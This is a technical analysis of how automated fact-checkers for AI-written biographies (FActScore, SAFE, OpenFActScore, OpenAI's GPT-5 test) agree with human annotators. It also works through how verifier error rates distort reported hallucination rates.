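The judge is also less accurate on longer answers. In tests by Valjakka and colleagues, the three judges closest to the main annotator disagreed with that annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Since one mistake anywhere can change the label for a whole answer, longer answers give the judge more chances to get it wrong. Checking claims one at a time should reduce this problem, but Valjakka and colleagues didn't test that.

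## How far verifiers agree with human fact-checkers

A verifier's agreement with human fact-checkers depends partly on the humans, who disagree with one another and sometimes make mistakes.

### How often two people agree

For FActScore, Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise and gave each a two-hour qualification test. Most biographies had one annotator, but two annotators labelled the same biographies for 10% of the 183 people. The two agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

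| Cause of the disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of a fact | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "was a producer". He produced one music video but isn't known as a producer. |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Boseman "became an African American pioneer". Wikipedia quotes a critic who called his career revolutionary. |
| Annotator's mistake | 21% | One annotator missed the table showing that Jack Leach bats left-handed. |
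| Implied but not stated | 16% | Leach "has since become" a member of the England Test team. He is a member, but it is less clear since when. |
| Strict or lenient reading | 11% | Leach made his debut "in March 2018". His page gives the month of his call-up but not of the match. |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became ambassador in 2008 or 2009. |
| Two people or things confused | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

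Better annotators could have avoided the mistakes and mix-ups, which account for about a quarter of the disagreements between annotators. No verifier can match both annotators when they disagree on a debatable claim, so one that matches a single annotator 90% of the time is doing about as well as a second person would.

People agree more when researchers remove the debatable material first. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) had three crowd workers check model-written sentences on many subjects against Wikipedia. They dropped every sentence that even one worker called subjective or hard to understand. Agreement on the rest was 0.91 for single sentences and 0.74 for sentences in paragraphs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A verifier that scores whole biographies also has to deal with sentences like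 the ones they removed.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose human checkers find support for 90 of 100 claims. A verifier that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches none of the ten errors. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if both raters assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. The table shows another verifier that also agrees with the humans on 90 claims.

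| | Human: supported | Human: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes** | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, the verifier and the human fact-checker would both accept 0.88 × 0.90 of the claims and both reject 0.12 × 0.10, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.804. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.49. For the verifier that passes everything, raw agreement is also 0.90, but $p_e$ is 0.90 too, so kappa is zero. If half of the claims were unsupported and the verifier still agreed on 90%, with equal numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims, kappa would be 0.80.

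Min and colleagues report agreement between their annotators only as percentages. If the biographies labeled by two annotators had the same mix of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims as the full set, kappa would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. The human labels are therefore good, but least certain for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three models.

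Kappa can also mislead when almost every label is the same. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated medical conversations and gave identical scores on one measure 97% of the time. Because nearly all the conversations got the top score, a few disagreements lowered kappa to −0.01. For a verifier that checks very accurate biographies, reporting percentage agreement, kappa and the two error rates together is safer.

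Raw agreement can hide large differences between verifiers. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compares two verifiers with human labels on scientific claims. VERISCORE agreed with the humans 69% of the time and another verifier, apparently OpenFActScore, 61% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.27 and 0.05. Two humans reached a kappa of only 0.30 with each other, but the paper warns against concluding that VERISCORE comes close to human performance, because the annotators worked mainly from the search snippets that VERISCORE had retrieved. If the snippets were wrong or incomplete, the humans and the verifier would make the same mistakes and appear to agree.

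### FActScore against its annotators

Min and colleagues compared the verifier's overall scores with the human ones, and separately tested how well it found unsupported claims. For the second test they used the F1 score, where $P$ is the share of rejected claims that humans also marked as unsupported, and $R$ is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejected:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

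The table gives both results as percentages. The word check hides each word of a claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is.

| Verifier | InstructGPT: score | F1 | ChatGPT: score | F1 | PerplexityAI: score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | – | 58.3 | – | 71.5 | – |
| Rejects every claim | 0.0 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 58.3 | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 | 61.2 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
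| Word check alone | 57.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 56.6 | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages and word check | 41.1 | 83.2 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 40.0 | 90.1 | 25.4 | 74.8 | 25.4 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages and word check | 37.3 | 86.6 | 53.6 | 77.8 | 62.8 | 60.8 |

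The paper's abstract reports an error of "less than 2%" in overall scores, but achieving this requires different verifiers for different subject models. Inst-LLaMA with the word check stays within two points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, while ChatGPT with passages does so only for PerplexityAI. No verifier tested does so for all three. A researcher with a new subject model and no human labels can't tell which verifier to trust. Min and colleagues recommend running these two verifiers and reporting how well their scores correlate.

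Inst-LLaMA with passages produced the most accurate score in the table, 71.6% for PerplexityAI against the human 71.5%, but it classified individual claims poorly, with an F1 of only 51.1%. If 28 of 100 claims are unsupported and a verifier rejects 14 of them and 14 supported claims, its mistakes cancel out in the overall score but its F1 is 50%. Inst-LLaMA with passages also ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, the reverse of the human ranking.

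An F1 of 51% is somewhat better than it sounds, because a high F1 is harder to reach when errors are rare. Rejecting every claim gives an F1 of 71.4% on InstructGPT's biographies but only 30.9% on PerplexityAI's. Inst-LLaMA with passages beats that baseline by 20 points on PerplexityAI and by only 7 on InstructGPT, where its F1 is much higher. The 30.9% also implies that about 18% of the PerplexityAI claims in the F1 test were unsupported, compared with 28.5% of those used for the human score, so the two tests may have used slightly different mixes of claims.

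In the F1 test, the verifiers received claims that people had already corrected, so the results measure retrieval and judgment but not mistakes in splitting text into claims.

### Newer judges, the same labels

Researchers still use these 2023 labels to test newer verifiers. For OpenFActScore, Lage and Ostermann gave the human-corrected claims to four open models and compared the resulting scores with the human ones.

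| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | 29.0 points |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 9.8 points |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 15.3 points |

Qwen's score is almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so the best judge again depends on the subject model. All four judges rank the three models correctly, but they show much smaller differences between the models than the annotators found. With Qwen, PerplexityAI's lead over InstructGPT is only a third of its real size.

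Lage and Ostermann also report a correlation above 0.99 between their full pipeline and the original FActScore on ten subject models. Correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one pipeline gives much lower scores. ChatGPT's biographies scored 25 points lower in the new setup, and GPT-4's also scored much lower. The correlation also compares two automated verifiers, so it doesn't measure agreement with human fact-checkers.

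The splitter may account for much of the 25-point drop. In the first test, which used human-corrected claims, Gemma scored ChatGPT's biographies only 5 points lower than the original ChatGPT judge had, and InstructGPT's about a point higher. The full pipeline also used Gemma as judge, but with Olmo as splitter. The two tests covered different people, so this is not certain.

Verifiers that use newer models still make errors in scoring individual biographies. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) ran three verifiers on the 157 ChatGPT biographies in FActScore's human-labelled set, with five open models as judges, including GLM-5 and several versions of Qwen 3.5. The verifiers' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.86 and 0.91. *LUQ* (2024) found a correlation of 0.88 between FActScore and human scores on 50 passages by another model, so two years of progress in judges has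 had little visible effect on this measure. Part of the reason may be annotators' mistakes, which no judge can predict.

The scores for single biographies were off by 8 to 10 points on average. In a biography with 35 claims, 8 points is a net difference of about three claims, and more verdicts could be wrong if some errors cancel out. The size of the judge mattered little. With Liu and colleagues' verifier, the average error was 8.2 points for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and 8.5 for one with 35 billion. How well a judge did could depend on the verifier, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the lowest error of all with this one (7.9 points) and the highest with RefChecker (10.1 points).

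*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 nano with two graduate students on 200 single claims from the FActScore dataset. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. With 200 claims, each figure could be off by about 6 points, so the model agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence of the model's reliability than it seems, because FActScore's annotators agreed with each other far more often. OpenAI reports a similar rate of agreement with humans, 75%, for its own GPT-5 grader, while Zhao and colleagues' BAFE agreed with a majority vote of three students 89% of the time.

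### SAFE and the word "superhuman"

Wei and colleagues, who built SAFE, ran it on claims that FActScore's annotators had already labelled. The Decoder reports that SAFE, with GPT-3.5 as its judge, agreed with the annotators on 72% of 16,011 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases, the annotators in 19, and neither in five. Wei and colleagues describe this as "superhuman" performance.

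The 72% agreement is modest, since a verifier that passed every claim would have agreed with the annotators on roughly 60% of claims. The argument for "superhuman" performance therefore depends on the 100 disagreements.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected to calling SAFE "superhuman". In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, he suggests that the word may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". ForkLog quotes more of his post, in which he admits that he couldn't work out much about the human subjects "on a quick read". *MAD-Fact* (2025) also calls the annotators crowdsourced. They were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a test and earned $15 to $25 an hour, so "underpaid crowd worker" understates their qualifications. But they weren't a newsroom's fact-checking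 desk, and Marcus is right that the comparison doesn't show that SAFE is better than one.

A bigger problem is that the annotators could use only English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched Google. If SAFE passed a claim such as the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, anyone who checked the web would conclude that SAFE was right, even though the annotator had followed the instructions.

This probably explains only some of the disagreements. Annotators marked about 27% of the 16,011 claims as unsupported, not counting irrelevant ones. If 10% of those had support elsewhere on the web, as in Min and colleagues' small sample, that would be about 430 claims, but SAFE and the annotators disagreed on almost 4,500. How irrelevant claims are treated could matter more, since the annotators put about 14% of claims in that group. SAFE has its own relevance check, and Amatya and colleagues cite an objection by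 VERISCORE's designers that this check also discards many verifiable claims.

The 76% is also hard to reconcile with other results from the same labels. If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, the sample implies that SAFE was about 93% accurate and the annotators about 77%. Two people who each made independent mistakes on 23% of claims would agree only about 65% of the time. FActScore's annotators agreed on 88% to 96%, so they would have to share most of their mistakes. Some of the shared mistakes could come from the annotators' restriction to Wikipedia, or from a stricter or looser standard in the review of the 100 cases.

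Min and colleagues found almost the opposite. They examined 30 disagreements between their own verifier and the annotators, and attributed only one to an error in the human label. Both teams were assessing their own work, since Min and colleagues had collected the labels and Wei and colleagues had built the verifier they tested.

A stronger test of whether verifiers are "superhuman" would compare them with professionals working from the same sources. For political claims, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a comparison of 15 models' ratings with those of the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact on more than 6,000 claims. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding whether a page supports a claim about someone's birthplace.

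### When the reference label is wrong

People miss evidence, particularly when in a hurry. *FEVER* (2018), an early fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, compared its ordinary annotators with others who had no suggested time limit and searched the whole encyclopedia. About 95% of the evidence the ordinary annotators chose was valid, but they found only 72% of what the others found. An "unsupported" label is therefore less reliable than a "supported" one, because an annotator who finds nothing may have stopped too early.

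Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 14 fact-checking datasets, which cover news, medicine, law and other subjects rather than biographies. Four language models judged 1,749 statements, and for about 40% of them at least one model contradicted the human label. Three automated reviewers then discarded cases where the model's reasoning looked incomplete, illogical or unfounded. Two of the researchers examined each of the remaining 344 cases.

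| Finding | Cases | Share of all 1,749 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Human label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The human label was wrong in 117 (63%) of the 185 cases with a clear answer. This supports the idea that a verifier is often right when it disagrees with a human, but the filter had kept only the disagreements in which a model gave a good argument. The 117 wrong labels are about 17% of all the disagreements, which numbered roughly 700. The researchers also read the model's reasoning before they decided, and a fluent argument may have persuaded them, though they initially agreed with each other in only 52.4% of cases. Nobody reviewed statements on which all four models agreed with the label, so some errors shared by the models and the label may remain.

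Ambiguity most often came from incomplete or indirect wording in the document. For example, a statement may give a person's full name when the document gives only part of it, a mismatch that is very common in biographies.

After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The four models that had found the suspect labels weren't in this ranking, but two of them also come from OpenAI, so o1 may have benefited from corrections that similar models had proposed.

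Labels for whole texts can also hide unsupported sentences. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied news summaries and other texts that people had marked as faithful to a source. By the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful, but the annotators often seemed to accept a text if most of it was right. Across four datasets, between 2% and 40% of the accepted texts contained a sentence that all five of the researchers' judge models rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unfaithful.

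When a dataset has only one label per answer, a judge can match the human labels better by overlooking small errors, so Zhang and colleagues warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean a better judge. This should be much less of a problem for FActScore, because its annotators labelled each claim separately.

### Deciding who was right

When a verifier disagrees with a human label, the verifier may well be right, especially if the annotator was hurried, had fewer sources or judged a whole text at once. The reported percentages don't show how often the verifier is right in disagreements about biographies, because the researchers chose which disagreements to review and, in at least one case, saw the model's argument before judging.

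A blind review would remove part of this uncertainty. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate phones, describes a design that could be used here. Two experts judged outputs without seeing which model had produced them, the reference labels, the automated scores or each other's judgments. Cases they flagged as uncertain went to a third expert.

For a biography, the reviewers should see the claim and the sentence it came from, but not the human's label or the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They also need a fixed rule on which sources to use. They should use the verifier's copy of Wikipedia to test whether it follows Wikipedia correctly, or a wider search to test whether the claim is true. In both cases they should be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive, so that debatable claims don't count in favor of either the human or the verifier.

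The sample should include claims on which the human and the verifier agreed. If it contains only disagreements, a reviewer who guesses one side's answer also knows the other's. Researchers would also miss the errors that both sides made, which inflate every agreement figure. The reviewers in *Verifying the Verifiers* needed about four minutes per case. At that speed, two independent reviews of 300 claims would take 40 hours and cost about $1,000 at the top rate that Min and colleagues paid.

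## How verifier errors change a reported hallucination rate

How far a verifier's score is off depends on how often it passes false claims, how often it flags correct ones, and what share of the subject model's claims are false. The same verifier can therefore understate the hallucination rate of an inaccurate model and overstate that of an accurate one.

### Both kinds of error in one equation

Let $h$ be the true error rate, the share of a model's claims that are false. Let $s$ be the share of false claims that the verifier flags (one minus the false acceptance rate), and let $f$ be the share of correct claims that it flags (the false alarm rate).

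Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about people and 100 are false. A verifier with $s$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.01 flags 80 of the false claims and 9 of the 900 correct ones. It reports a hallucination rate of 8.9%, when the true rate is 10%. For any model, the reported rate $r$ is

$$r=s\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

The first term represents the errors the verifier caught, and the second represents its false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for accuracy instead of error. The equation applies to any task in which a language model marks answers as right or wrong.

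The equation can be written as $r=f+(s-f)h$, which is a straight line in $h$. The reported rate is $f$ for a model that makes no false claims and $s$ for a model whose claims are all false. If $s$ and $f$ are equal, the verifier is equally likely to flag true and false claims, so every model has the same reported rate.

### Errors that cancel out

The share of claims on which the verifier is wrong is the sum of its two kinds of mistake, while the bias in its overall score is the difference between them:

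$$\text{wrong verdicts}=f(1-h)+(1-s)h\qquad\qquad r-h=f(1-h)-(1-s)h$$

In the example, the verifier missed 20 false claims and flagged 9 correct ones. It was wrong on 29 claims (2.9%), but its score was off by only 11 claims, or 1.1 points.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out exactly, as they almost did when one FActScore verifier gave PerplexityAI 71.6% against a human score of 71.5%, at only one true error rate:

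$$h^*=\frac{f}{f+(1-s)}$$

For a verifier with $s$ = 0.82 and $f$ = 0.02, that rate is 10%. The table shows the same verifier's results for other models.

| True error rate | Reported rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 26.0% | 6.8% |

The verifier makes the fewest mistakes on the most accurate model. Almost 98% of its verdicts on that model's claims are correct, but the error rate it reports is nearly three times the true rate. When errors are rare, high claim-level agreement therefore doesn't ensure an accurate reported error rate.

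Lee and colleagues give an example of a weaker judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The error rate it reports is accurate for a model that makes errors 25% of the time, too high for better models, and too low for worse ones.

Researchers validate some verifiers on the 2023 FActScore labels, in which annotators found no support for about 42% of ChatGPT's claims in biographies. A verifier that estimates the overall error rate correctly or slightly too low on those biographies can still overestimate it for a model that is wrong only 1% of the time.

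### A twentyfold gap that looks ninefold

Take two models with true error rates of 20% and 1%, and a verifier with $s$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.01 for both. The reported rates are

$$0.8\times0.20+0.01\times0.80=16.8\%$$

$$0.8\times0.01+0.01\times0.99\approx1.8\%$$

The worse model makes errors 20 times as often, but its published rate is only about nine times as high because of false alarms. These add less than one percentage point to each rate, which hardly changes the 16.8% but accounts for more than half of the 1.8%. If $f$ were zero, the verifier would report 16% and 0.8%. The ratio would then be 20 whatever share of errors the verifier missed, provided the share was the same for both models.

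The distortion grows as models improve. Suppose a developer halves the better model's error rate from 1% to 0.5%. The reported rate falls by only about a fifth, from 1.8% to 1.4%. Even a perfect model would get 1%, because the verifier wrongly flags 1% of true claims. When a model makes few errors, most of the reported rate therefore comes from the verifier's mistakes.

### How a worse model can come out ahead

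If $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models and $s$ is larger than $f$, the more accurate model gets the lower reported rate, apart from random variation in the sample. The order can reverse only if the verifier makes mistakes at different rates on the two models' claims.

Let one model have a true error rate of 10% and another 12%, with $f$ = 0.02 for both. The verifier catches 90% of the first model's errors but only 60% of the second's:

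$$0.9\times0.10+0.02\times0.90=10.8\%$$

$$0.6\times0.12+0.02\times0.88\approx9.0\%$$

The second model makes more false claims but gets the better score. This reversal happens whenever the verifier catches fewer than about 75% of the second model's errors.

A verifier might catch fewer of one model's errors than another's because its judge learned the same false facts as that model, or because more of that model's errors are made-up claims that no page contradicts.

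Differences in $f$ between models can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 2% and the verifier catches 80% of their errors. If it wrongly flags 1% of the first model's correct claims and 3% of the second's, the reported error rates are 2.6% and 4.5%. The second model then seems much less accurate, perhaps only because it includes true details about less documented parts of people's lives.

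### From single claims to whole biographies

Developers sometimes report the share of responses that contain at least one error. False alarms do more damage here, because one is enough to spoil a whole response. If a biography has 30 claims, all correct, and the verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, the probability that it flags at least one is

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx45\%$$

This assumes that the false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a thin Wikipedia page can cause several in one biography. With the same average of 0.6 false alarms per biography, the verifier would mark only 2% of biographies as containing an error if it wrongly flagged all 30 claims in some and none in the rest, but 60% if it never wrongly flagged more than one claim per biography.

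Real errors compound in the same way. If errors are independent, a model that is wrong on 1% of claims makes at least one error in 26% of 30-claim biographies. The verifier from the twentyfold example would report at least one error in 42% of them.

The share of responses that contain an error also depends on how much a model writes. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed the gap to the new model making more claims per response. The first figure presumably means that errors per claim fell by 23%. If so, a modest increase in length could explain the gap. For example, if a model went from 20 claims per response with a 5% error rate to 25 claims with a 3.85% error rate, the share of responses containing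 an error would fall only from about 64% to about 62.5%.

### OpenAI's biography test for GPT-5

The August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, includes enough detail to apply the equation to a real case. OpenAI used the biography prompts from FActScore and two sets of prompts that a language model wrote for LongFact. One LongFact set covers specific things, including people and places, and the other covers broad concepts.

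The o3 model lists the claims in a response, then checks them in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. The prompt for the listing step states that each claim should be listed only once and that a response may contain up to 100. The prompt for the checking step allows up to three web searches per claim and requires links and excerpts as evidence.

The judge is instructed not to count an error when the evidence contradicts a claim as o3 rewrote it in the first step but doesn't contradict the original response. This should lower $f$, because o3 can attach a wrong name or alias to a true statement when rewriting it.

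For models that had to answer without web access, OpenAI also told the judge to ignore statements about what the web contains, even false ones, such as that no reliable information about a person is available online. The judge therefore doesn't penalize a model for answering that it found nothing about somebody.

The published results appear only as bar charts. The table gives the rates for biographies.

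| Subject model | With browsing | Without browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | – | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | – | 5.6% |

Assigning the bars to the models this way fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets, with and without browsing. For biographies, o3 makes 5.7 times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking with browsing and 6.5 times as many without.

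Biographies had the highest rate of the three sets for every model. The difference was largest for o4-mini without browsing, which had a rate of 2.3% on broad concepts and 37.7% on people. Models may know less about individuals, but $f$ could also be higher because true details about individuals are harder to find. The published rates don't separate the two explanations.

### What happened to the "unsure" claims?

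OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted claims that o3 marked as unsure, either in the section on hallucinations or in the appendix with the grading prompts. It writes that it follows FActScore and LongFact in reporting error rates per claim, but that doesn't settle the question, because FActScore has no verdict for unsure claims.

The low rates suggest that OpenAI did not count unsure claims as errors. If it had, the rates would mean that o3 marked no more than 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as either false or unsure. By comparison, LLMpedia's judge found insufficient evidence for about 30% of the claims in GPT-5 mini's articles. However, that judge used a more restricted set of sources, and many of the articles weren't about people.

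Whether claims the grader is unsure about count as errors could change the comparison considerably. Suppose OpenAI counted only false claims, and o3, as the grader, was unsure about another 4% of each model's claims. Counting those as errors would raise gpt-5-thinking's rate from 1.0% to 5.0% and o3's from 5.7% to 9.7%. The o3 rate would then be less than twice the gpt-5-thinking rate, instead of almost six times as high.

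The treatment of unsure claims also affects $s$, the share of invented claims the verifier catches. The judge has to explain how the evidence contradicts a claim before calling it false, so if unsure claims don't count as hallucinations, the verifier can have a very low false alarm rate and still miss most invented claims.

### The 75% agreement belongs to another test

OpenAI does not report how often the o3 judge in the biography test agrees with human checkers. The 75% agreement it does report comes from a different evaluation, in which a grader with web access looked for minor and major errors in responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations.

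The 75% agreement rate can't be carried over to the biography judge. When there are only two labels, a human and a grader disagree on a claim only if one of them flags it and the other doesn't, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of the shares they each flag. With browsing, the judge flagged 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. For the two to disagree on 25%, humans would have to call at least 24% of the claims false.

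By the same reasoning, the grader and the humans can't both have judged nearly all the claims in the ChatGPT validation correct. The share the grader flagged plus the share the humans flagged must be at least 25%, unless some of the disagreement concerned a third label or the line between minor and major errors. The sample may have contained unusually difficult claims. OpenAI doesn't give the sample's size or say how it chose the claims.

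To explain the modest agreement, OpenAI says its researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans". This is plausible, since people often stop searching too early. If the grader was right in most disagreements, its $s$ is higher and its $f$ lower than a comparison with the human labels would suggest.

But "tends to" doesn't specify a rate. If the grader was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, the share in Wei and colleagues' review of SAFE, it would be wrong on 6% of all claims, which is higher than the hallucination rate of any model in the biography test with browsing. The inspection also covered only claims on which the grader and the humans disagreed, so it couldn't reveal errors that both missed. And because the humans checked claims that the grader had extracted, the comparison leaves out false statements that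 the grader never listed.

For the same conversations, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 65% lower than o3's and that 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. If $s$ and $f$ were the same for both models, false alarms would make 65% an underestimate of the reduction per claim. If the grader missed a larger share of gpt-5-thinking's errors than of o3's, 65% could be an overestimate.

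### Which conclusions hold up

With browsing, OpenAI's biography judge flagged 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in total, so false alarms can't have exceeded 1.0% of the claims. Gemini Pro had an 11% false alarm rate when it used Google on Spanish biographies. A judge with that rate would report a hallucination rate near 11% even for a model with almost no errors, so OpenAI's judge must have had a much lower false alarm rate on these texts.

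There is no such limit on the errors it missed. The closest recent evidence is *MonperrusBench*, in which Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, a subject on which he could recognise every mistake. He also tested language models as judges, and the best reached an F1 of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations, which is compatible with $s$ of about 0.93.

The F1 score doesn't determine the false alarm rate $f$, however. Suppose a judge catches 93% of errors and 93% of its flags are right. Then $f$ is 7% if half of the test claims were false, but 0.8% if only a tenth were. For a new model with a true error rate of 1%, the reported rate would be 7.9% in the first case and 1.7% in the second. One man's biography is also a narrow test, and a judge that must search for evidence about unfamiliar people may do worse.

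The next table shows what the true rates behind OpenAI's 1.0% and 5.7% would be under different assumptions, calculated by solving the equation for $h$.

| Share of errors caught | False alarm rate | gpt-5-thinking, true rate | o3, true rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for both | 0% for both | 1.1% | 6.3% | 5.7 |
| 60% for both | 0% for both | 1.7% | 9.5% | 5.7 |
| 90% for both | 0.5% for both | 0.6% | 5.8% | 10.4 |
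| 50% for gpt-5-thinking, 90% for o3 | 0% for both | 2.0% | 6.3% | 3.2 |
| 90% for both | 0% for gpt-5-thinking, 3% for o3 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 2.8 |

In all five cases, gpt-5-thinking makes fewer false claims than o3. If the judge raised no false alarms and caught 90% of o3's errors, it would have to catch fewer than 16% of gpt-5-thinking's errors to reverse that order. In Kim and colleagues' Spanish tests, which used background text written by GPT-4, the judge caught about two thirds of the false claims in Gemini Pro's biographies and only about a fifth of those in GPT-4's, though the second figure is based on few cases. Even a difference that large wouldn't reverse the order of gpt-5-thinking and o3.

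o3 was also the judge. If it missed more errors in its own biographies than in the others, its true error rate is higher than the reported rate, and the real gap is wider.

The claim of "over 5 times fewer" is less certain. The true ratio could be about three if gpt-5-thinking's remaining errors are harder to catch, or if the judge raised more false alarms on o3's claims. It could also be ten or more, because even a small false alarm rate, if it were the same for both models, would account for much of gpt-5-thinking's 1.0%. The rates themselves are also uncertain, and a true rate of 2% for gpt-5-thinking would be twice the published one.

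The evidence that browsing reduces hallucinations looks strong. For gpt-5-thinking, the reported rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0% when the model could search. The judge may catch fewer errors in this setting, because a model that browses may copy an error from a page that the judge later accepts as evidence. But if the judge caught 90% of errors without browsing and raised no false alarms in either setting, the share it caught would have to fall to about 24% with browsing to account for the whole improvement.

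Verifier errors can reverse smaller differences between models. With browsing, o3 has a reported hallucination rate of 5.7% and o4-mini has one of 5.1%. If the judge caught 80% of o3's errors and 70% of o4-mini's, with a false alarm rate of 0.5% for both, o3's true rate would be 6.5% and o4-mini's would be 6.6%. Similarly, gpt-5-thinking and its mini version both have a reported rate of 1.0%, but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

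The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o is just as sensitive to the judge's errors. Without browsing, gpt-5-main had a slightly higher hallucination rate on biographies, at 6.9% against 5.6%, although OpenAI found that its rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's in typical ChatGPT conversations with browsing. gpt-5-main may have been less accurate about people, or the judge may have caught 90% of its errors but only 70% of GPT-4o's. In the second case, if the judge also wrongly flagged 1% of correct claims, the true rates would be about 6.6% for gpt-5-main and 6.7% for GPT-4o.

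The GPT-5 card also reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for o3, a much smaller improvement than on biographies. The questions in SimpleQA are fixed, whereas a model writing a biography can leave out details it is unsure of. The larger improvement on biographies may therefore come more from better choices about what to include than from better recall of facts.

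### Later system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 that December, reports hallucination rates on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations but has no separate biography test. A grader with web access checked the responses. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. If the grader had a false alarm rate of half a percent, false alarms would make up at least half of the reported errors.

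The hallucination section gives no figure for agreement with humans. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes some apparent failures in its safety tests to grader errors, which its researchers found by inspecting individual cases. Those tests concern other behaviour, but they show that OpenAI's graders can raise false alarms.

In 2026, OpenAI moved to a different kind of test, based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new model makes any error in its response and how often it repeats the flagged error (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI had also listed this as the hallucination test in its card for GPT-5.5.

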